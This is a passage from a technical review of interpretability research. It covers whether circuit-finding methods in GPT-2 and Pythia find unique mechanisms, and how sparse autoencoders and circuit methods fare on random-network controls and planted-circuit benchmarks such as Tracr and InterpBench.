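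They would judge explanations by how well they predict what a system does with new inputs or after further training. If a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, the step-by-step explanation implies that the child should also be able to do this with a pair of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. By this standard, the maps that failed on new names explain little, however well they scored on familiar ones. It also gives a practical reason to prefer linear maps where they generalise better, without assuming that all variables are linear.

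Judging explanations by what they will be used for can still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Nobody needs to choose between explanations that agree about everything they will be used for. The two readings of the XOR circuit, however, disagree about whether changing neuron D would affect the output. Either reading works for predicting the circuit's answers, but anyone who plans to edit the circuit needs to know which is right.

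## When two circuits barely overlap, are they different mechanisms?

The networks with thousands of valid explanations were tiny, but in 2026 two studies of real language models also found very different circuits for the same task. They drew opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues concluded that a model can have many mechanisms for one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that one mechanism can yield many circuits. The papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, so they don't come from rival camps.

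### Searching for a different circuit

Chen and colleagues built on DiscoGP, a mask-training method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). DiscoGP gives each edge an adjustable number ℓ and converts it to a value σ(ℓ) between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Training minimises a loss, to which they added the last term:

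loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

- Fidelity is low if the circuit gives the same answers as the full model.
- Sparsity is the sum of σ(ℓ) over all edges, divided by the number of edges.
- Completeness is low if the rest of the network does the task badly without the circuit.
- Overlap is the same sum as sparsity, but only over edges that earlier circuits already use.

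The analyst sets the weights λ. Keeping an edge that an earlier circuit used adds a penalty of λ₁ + λ₃ instead of λ₁, so the search reuses that edge only if the alternatives are worse.

This search produced the two IOI circuits with an overlap of 4.1%. Both circuits score the right name higher on every prompt, even with every other edge set to zero. With either circuit removed, the rest of GPT-2 gets about 46% of prompts right, slightly worse than guessing. When Chen and colleagues left out the penalty and changed only the seed, two circuits with perfect accuracy overlapped by 18.5%. They warn that analysts could mistake this overlap for stability. On eight other tasks, involving grammar and Python documentation, the penalty produced pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies of at least 91%.

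The two IOI circuits differ much less in their nodes, sharing 64% of them. But each circuit uses around 70% of all nodes, so two random selections of that size would share about 54%.

The standard for success is also fairly loose, because a circuit only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' own results suggest this matters. They ran the method from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* with different seeds and two training objectives. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the least similar pair overlapped by 0.34. When the circuits only had to do the task, the lowest overlap was 0.064. Chen and colleagues think the first objective makes the circuits look consistent by keeping edges that have nothing to do with the task. Fewer alternative circuits can also meet the first objective,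 because it requires them to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

The completeness scores cast more doubt on there being two separate mechanisms. If a network has two independent routes to the answer, removing one leaves the other working. Removing the first IOI circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the model fails. Either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the model's other edges are switched off. Either way, the second circuit isn't an independent route that the full model could use when the first is removed.

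### A core of 11 edges

Chen and colleagues then repeated the penalised search 20 times. The circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 were in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

Those 11 shared edges are unlikely to be a coincidence. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would use about 14,300 edges. The 11 edges alone are also enough to get over 90% of prompts right. The overlap score counts every edge equally, so it can be close to zero even when two circuits share the few edges that account for most of their performance.

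Chen and colleagues searched these 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked and found one with three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit gets 86.7% of prompts right. Removing these three edges from the circuits they had already found cut the average accuracy to 52.3%. When they banned all three from the search, the search no longer found any circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

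They still argue that the three edges aren't indispensable, because searches without them succeeded when the task was limited to one order of the names. But this limit makes the task much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can pick it without noticing which name is repeated. Chen and colleagues also removed the edges from the full model. Accuracy stayed above 99% after any one removal and fell to about 31% after any two. This is puzzling, because the three edges form a single chain, so removing any one of them already breaks it.

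The three-edge circuit may work very differently from how GPT-2 normally does the task. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head has to spread its attention evenly. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. One name occurs twice, so the head would probably lower that name's logit more and leave the other name ahead. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit.

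### The theoretical argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Round the logits to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. Circuits with s edges can then produce at most this many different sets of results:

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

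B is the largest contribution that any edge can make, and D is the total number of logits across all the prompts. If there are more circuits than possible results, at least two circuits must give the same result. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three edges from ten, but two logits that can each take ten values give only 100 possible results, so some circuits must match. With enough circuits per result, some matching pair must also have a low overlap. Small differences in the logits don't change the answer if the right answer leads by a large enough margin.

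The argument shows only that two circuits match each other, and two useless circuits could match just as well. The theorem's conclusion that both do the task relies on the assumption that their logits are already close to the full model's. The theorem also leaves out layer normalisation and relies on edge effects being approximately linear.

Even the proof's counting step covers little of the real case. The proof uses one edge per head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. With 156 or more logits, the proof would not guarantee redundancy even if each logit could take only two values. The theory makes redundancy plausible, but the evidence for it in GPT-2 has to come from the experiments.

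### The same task with rarer words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed all the bands and sampled common words more often. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

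The circuits depended on the band, and circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. But the differences between bands were small compared with those between repeat runs. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges specific to one band help mainly on that band. They added these edges to the universal core, the edges that appear in all five conditions, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the other conditions. Edges specialised for rare words, for example, should help much more on rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the other conditions, so 97% of the gain transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred.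 Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation: the circuits look specialised, but their functions don't differ in a corresponding way.

The transfer result may be less surprising than it looks. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and says elsewhere that these edges contribute almost nothing to closing the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. But the reported gains equal that whole gap, so the added set probably included edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which one would expect to help in several of them.

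A simpler test is to run each complete circuit on the other bands. On average, accuracy was only two or three points lower than on the circuit's own band. In the largest model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges that the common-word circuits use. A second task, subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation. Rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger on that task, and the accuracy difference was reversed in four of the five models.

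The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core (the edges that appear in all five conditions) and the full circuit. In the largest model, the universal core alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear every time is misleading when edges can replace one another. If a mechanism needs any one of three equivalent edges, each run may keep a different one, and none of the three will appear in every circuit. The shrinking intersection that Chen and colleagues found over 20 runs is therefore weak evidence against a common mechanism.

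Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. This result is less informative about the mechanism because the swaps worked best late in the network, in the last layer for two of the models. By then the activation may already contain the finished answer, however the model arrived at it.

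### A control with two known routes

A test that never finds a difference would also produce these results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of each prompt is a cue. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a table memorised during training.

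They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, they checked whether the rules used different components. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only the copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired only the memorised table. They then ran the same analysis on these six.

| | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of gain that transfers |
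|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Two-route control | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The test clearly detects different mechanisms when one route depends mainly on attention and the other on MLP blocks, but this is an easy case. The control doesn't show that the test could distinguish two routes through similar attention heads in a pretrained model. The main experiment could also have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

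### Keeping all of a node's connections

How analysts run a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level evaluation keeps normal values only on the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps them on every edge out of a node if the circuit contains at least one of those edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so selecting one of them under source-level evaluation effectively adds the other 408.

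Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the universal core of Pythia-1.4b got about 12% of prompts right when tested at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, an increase of 85 points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The extra edges at the source level restore routes that ACDC had removed, so a very incomplete circuit can look almost perfect.

Source-level evaluation also makes different circuits look equivalent. If two circuits select different edges from the same set of heads and MLP blocks, the evaluation runs the same network for both, so their scores are identical whether or not the selected edges do the same job.

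### Do interchangeable circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale argues that circuits from different settings aren't interchangeable, because kappa, which measures their agreement beyond chance on individual prompts, was close to zero. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, so the many tiny, inaccurate circuits in the sample can't fully explain the low agreement.

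Such a low kappa doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and fail on different ones. They agree on 90 prompts. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative:

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

The two circuits could still use the same mechanism and differ only in which small contributions they leave out. If one circuit is right on every prompt and the other isn't, kappa is 0. For Chen and colleagues' two perfect circuits, it would be undefined (0/0).

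The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report has the same weakness. In the four larger models, their circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies were 88% to 96%, so unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. These circuits might therefore also look unrelated by Mahale's measure, although they transfer well between conditions.

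Mahale's result counts against treating the circuits as exact substitutes, particularly when individual prompts matter, but it doesn't refute the claim that different circuits can come from one mechanism. Comparing how strongly each circuit prefers the right name on each prompt would be more informative, because it would also use the prompts that both circuits get right.

### Found or built?

Training a mask can also create a working circuit that the full network never uses. The clearest examples come from image classifiers with random weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that an untrained network recognised 80% of handwritten digits after selected weights were switched off, compared with 10% for guessing. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) improved the search for which weights to keep until the masked network matched a trained one. According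 to *Slot Machines* (2021), this also worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where a masked random network matched a smaller trained one.

These masks chose among the millions of individual weights in a large image network. A mask on GPT-2's 32,491 edges has far fewer options, so the image results don't show that one could build an IOI circuit from random weights. However, they do mean that good performance after a search doesn't prove the network already had the mechanism.

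Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested whether mask training can find a circuit for a rule that a trained language model hasn't learned. The models followed the design in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which most weights are zero, but had only two layers and were trained on simple stories. Drori invented a nonsense task where the right continuation of a sentence is "is" if it mentions a man and "when" if it mentions a woman. Mask training found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible version of the task, which uses "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

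Another experiment found circuits that followed the wrong rule. The prompts were like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the prompts used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well. Many of these failed when both names had the same gender, as circuits using the second rule would. The full model got 81% of those same-gender prompts right, so it couldn't have been relying on that rule.

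Drori also compared the nodes' activations before and after pruning. In one circuit, a node responded to whether a sentence was a question, but it didn't in the full model. In another, a head that normally attends to the name attended evenly to every word. That circuit still worked because the parts it kept carried information only from names. The three-edge IOI circuit would have to work in a similar way.

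Layer normalisation can artificially improve a small circuit's performance. Pruning shrinks the activations, but the final rescaling enlarges them again, so a weak signal can produce a confident answer. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that replacing them with their average values would have been more faithful. Chen and colleagues also set removed edges to zero.

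One reader replied that if you search through enough scraps of metal, you will eventually find one that works as a screw, but looking at a real screw can still tell you what it is for. This is fair, and some searches do find the real mechanism. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that mask training perfectly recovered the known circuits in two Tracr models. In a model nobody designed, it is hard to tell the real mechanism from a part that merely does the same job. Another reader suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to restore, as adversarial parameter decomposition does with pieces of the weights. A circuit that works only when everything else is off would fail this test.

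### Backup heads are a different case

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over only after damage. These heads don't fully explain why two circuits can barely overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that their own circuits are different because all of them are active in the undamaged model.

Their experiments don't fully establish this. Setting about 96% of the model's edges to zero to run a circuit severely damages the model, so some of the circuits may rely on heads that act only as backups in a normal run. The model fails when a circuit is removed, so at least some of that circuit's edges matter, but these may be the few edges that the circuits share. A direct check would be to compare each part's activations in the circuit with its activations in the intact model, as Drori did.

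Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the full model has several independent pathways. Different circuits can also result from a search that is noisy or has to choose between interchangeable edges. They think only targeted ablation of several circuits could show whether the model has separate pathways.

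## What do the methods find when the right answer is known?

Disputes about circuits in GPT-2 are hard to settle because nobody knows how GPT-2 does the task. Researchers can instead test their methods on cases where they know the answer. In a negative control, the structure they are looking for is absent, so a sound method should find nothing, or at least score much worse than usual. In a positive control, someone has planted the structure, and a sound method should find it. Both controls are necessary, because a method that finds plausible parts everywhere may well find the planted ones too.

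In the failed negative control described earlier, Sutter and colleagues perfectly aligned an algorithm with untrained Pythia models. Researchers have also run several negative controls on SAEs.

### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

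- Fully randomised: random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as in the trained weight matrix.
- Randomised except for the embeddings: the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output keep their trained values.
- Step 0: the model has the weights it started with, before any training.

A noise control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so nothing in the model's input identified two occurrences of "cat" as the same word. Nobody should be able to describe what a latent in this model responds to.

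A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read the passages where each latent was most active and wrote a description of that latent. It then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in passages it was shown. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1b, a tiny SAE with four active latents reconstructed the activations clearly worse than a normal one, but its latents were about as easy to describe.

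A different measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share pᵢ of its activation that fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, because most of the random models' latents responded to one or a few tokens. For example, the step 0 version of the largest model had latents for "trainers", "papers" and "Fest", while a latent from the trained version responded to phrases about economic development.

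The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents were active on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

### What a random network preserves

One reply is that the SAE results on the random networks were correct. A random network still gives every token its own vector and transforms that vector consistently. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z records which few features are present. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the feature directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. The description "papers" is then correct, but it doesn't show that the network learned to detect the word.

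Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves, and their toy experiments suggest that random MLP blocks may make activations sparser than the inputs were. They don't know which effect matters more in a transformer. They claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

The argument would also explain why an earlier study of chess-playing networks found a much clearer difference between trained and random weights. In text, a rare concept often has its own word, so the input already separates many of the concepts the SAE is meant to find. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, has no single token and may not be rare. Stability across seeds may be a better measure than descriptions for language models too, since it fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised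 GPT-2.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects most interpretability methods. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some passed by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

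The paper reproduces the mistake in a copy of BERT (an older Google language model) with random weights. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but correcting for the number of tests would remove these results. Probing is a harder case. The analyst trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on a random network can do much better than guessing, even after correcting for multiple tests.

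The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine match, p is about 0.1. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches.

Using 100 random networks changed the results considerably. Probes for positive and negative reviews did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations, and this time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing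 them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

A random network preserves a lot of information about which words are in a review, and a classifier can do fairly well using words like "terrible". The test measures what training adds to that, so it doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The result depends on what the analyst randomises. Randomising everything tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything.

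The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". A circuit can fit the trained network far better than any random one and still be only one of several that fit equally well.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three handicapped SAEs:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
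- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual tests measure how well an SAE finds real features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three handicapped ones. Korznikov and colleagues report that it doesn't. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. On probing, which here means recognising a concept such as a profession from a single latent, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, where the aim is to change one fact in the model, such as moving Paris to Japan, without changing others, such as the language Parisians speak.

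These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline comparison somewhat overstates how well the handicapped SAEs do. In the table, the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, and neither does well on both. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each comparison had only three seeds.

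The editing results from the other two layers are also hard to interpret. The score averages two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always fail at the first and always succeed at the second. In those layers, the handicapped SAEs scored close to the fully trained SAEs, but the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than doing nothing.

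The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector made of 0.8 times its random starting direction and 0.6 times a real feature's direction satisfies the rule, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity near zero. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random starting vector being close enough to point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a vector that points partly towards the feature may still be useful. Partial alignment is less able to explain why tightening the rule to 0.95, which limits the similarity to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

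A simpler explanation for the interpretability result is that automatic descriptions are about when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is therefore the more relevant test, and only about 30% of the latents in that case scored above 0.7. This suggests that SAEs learn something about when their latents should be active. Some random encoder vectors also gave easily described latents, because a few of the 73,728 vectors will match almost any concept by chance.

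A defender of SAEs could also argue that concepts correspond to groups of latents. When Korznikov and colleagues let the probe use five latents instead of one, the fully trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best handicapped one scored 0.80, a slightly larger gap than with one latent.

Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that the decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE hardly move early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting values. If many stay there, that would help explain why SAEs with different seeds end up with different latents. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general, and the evidence supports that more modest conclusion.

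### Features that seem to belong to one model

A second model can sometimes serve as the negative control. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied what changes when developers turn a base language model into a chat assistant. They used a crosscoder, here an SAE trained on both models at once. Each latent has one activation, f, but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector shrinks to zero, the latent appears to represent something that only the chat model has.

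Earlier work had found three neat groups of latents: base-only, shared and chat-only. Minder and colleagues show that the training objective can produce this pattern by itself. To keep few latents active, it adds a penalty for each latent:

penalty = f × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

If a concept is weaker in the base model, dropping its base vector can reduce the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The latent then looks chat-only although the concept is in both models. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two. One shared latent with f = 1 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept have a combined penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

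One check on each supposedly chat-only latent measures how well a scaled copy of it accounts for the base model's activations. If the best scale for the base model is close to the best scale for the chat model, the concept is in both models. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the crosscoder's 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents failed this check.

Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, removed most of the problem. Training no longer directly rewards shrinking vectors, and splitting a concept uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the check, including latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

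An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported the scaling check. They added chat latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of its answers, while the other half closed only 6%. With the original crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest, but ranking them by the scaling check did identify those that closed more of the gap.

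In this case, the method clearly created a division that the models don't have. The corrected version still can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that training made the model use in new situations.

### Recovering planted features

For a positive control, researchers can make up activations from features they have chosen and see whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. Heap and colleagues had run an easier test of the same kind for their toy experiments:

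| Data | Features | Dimensions | Present at once | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | Nearly all, with the right sparsity penalty |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK 99.9%, three other designs almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK 43%, three other designs 7–9% |

The three other designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. When some features were common and others rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them missed more than 90% of the features. An analyst could not detect this from the explained variance alone.

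The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Feature frequencies could range from once in 16 examples to once in 300,000, and were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With this spread, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain a lot of variance while recovering almost none of the others. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK still explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, so a dictionary can also reconstruct fairly well when almost all its directions are wrong.

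Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder than their synthetic data, because real features are correlated. They got similar results on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again did best. But their own data may be harder than a language model's in another way, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions, while their Gemma SAEs had one active latent for every 14. The test by Heap and colleagues had one for every 51. Nobody knows the right ratio for a language model, and it seems to matter a great deal.

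TopK's success is puzzling because a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE can represent the same dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit on every example makes training less likely to settle on a wrong one. They also doubt that the advantage extends to real models, because handicapped TopK SAEs did about as well as trained ones in tests on Gemma. But if those tests can't detect whether an SAE has found the real features, a tie can't show that TopK has failed to find them. A better reason for doubt is that Gerasimov and colleagues found TopK latents to be less stable across seeds in GPT-2.

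### Compiling a program into a transformer

Testing circuit methods against a right answer requires a whole network with a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces one by compiling a program directly into weights, with no training. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble what a transformer can do. Operations on one token at a time become MLP blocks, and operations that combine tokens become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses.

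The program in Miller and colleagues' example, which calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, works like this on the input "xacx":

1. An MLP block marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

A transformer always starts with attention and ends with an MLP block, so the compiled model also has an attention layer before step 1 and an MLP block after step 2. Neither does anything, so a circuit method should reject both and keep the two working parts.

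The methods do very well on models compiled with Tracr. All three that Miller and colleagues tested recovered a Tracr circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the right kind of ablation. Mask training on edges perfectly recovered two Tracr circuits. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) expanded the set of test cases to 121 programs with their compiled weights.

But compiled models may be too easy a test. Most of their weights are exactly zero, and their variables don't share directions the way features in trained networks seem to. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Compression removed unneeded variables and made less important ones overlap. But parts that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterwards, so compression doesn't make those parts harder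 to reject.

### Training a network around a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to particular heads or MLP blocks. During training, they applied interchange interventions to those parts and rewarded the network when its output changed as the algorithm's would.

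This alone doesn't keep the computation inside the circuit. For example, one part outside the circuit could add x to the output and another could subtract it. The two would cancel out in every normal run and whenever training changed only the assigned parts, but ablating either one would change the output. Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit affected the output under the original form of this training. Their stricter version also swaps the values of the outside parts and penalises any change in the output.

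The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested circuit methods on 16 of the Tracr-based models and scored how well each method separated circuit edges from other edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat a mask-training method that works on nodes, and would score higher in about 74% of random pairings of their scores. Ordinary EAP did poorly, although Syed and colleagues had found it better than ACDC on average when they tested both on circuits identified by hand.

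This ranking should be more trustworthy than the older one because the right answer is known. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models have very small gradients, perhaps because they trained the models until every swap gave the right result. EAP depends on gradients, so its poor score may partly reflect how they built the benchmark. EAP-IG also uses gradients but did well, so the problem doesn't affect all gradient-based methods equally.

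The planted circuits aren't a perfect ground truth either. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the parts outside the circuit with zeros instead of values from other inputs, some of those parts affected the output. The strict training only stops an outside part from carrying information about the input, so the part can still supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Whether it belongs to the circuit then depends on the ablation method, as it did for the Tracr edge that carried only token positions.

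### Toy models for parameter decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested parameter decomposition on a small network with 100 separate inputs. A full decomposition had split the network into 100 mechanisms, one for each input. They then ran their targeted method on just three inputs, and it found exactly three mechanisms, which stayed inactive when other inputs were present. The method had room for only five components and took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

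A recovery rate of three out of three is encouraging, but the expected answer is less certain than with Tracr because the network learned these mechanisms instead of having them written into its weights. The expected answer comes from the structure of the task and from another version of parameter decomposition, so a mistake shared by the two versions could go unnoticed.

### Planted circuits and ordinary networks

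Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with a single task won't be reliable on a large language model. That argument is reasonable when a method misses an obvious mechanism, but less convincing if the benchmark has peculiarities, such as tiny gradients, that ordinary models may not share. When they checked how realistic their models were, the weights in one of them were distributed much more like a normally trained network's than Tracr's were. ACDC's pruning also affected their models' accuracy more like it affected a normally trained network's, though neither check shows that the models' mechanisms are similar to those of such a network.

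Success is harder to extrapolate because strict training removes every other route to the answer, which ordinary training isn't designed to do. Even the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched had 85 circuits that got every answer right. A perfect score on InterpBench shows that a method can find the circuit when there is only one, but not what the method would return from a network with several.

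*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even someone who believes every network has one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. That person might say the benchmarks are right to assume a single answer, but the existence of a true algorithm doesn't help if the tests can't identify it.

Benchmarks could instead be built with several correct answers, to test whether a method finds them all. Vigouroux and Sharkey's toy model with two redundant copying routes is a small example. Their method left many of the redundant components undescribed, a fault that a benchmark with only one route could not have revealed.

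## Are groups of neurons found by clustering real modules?

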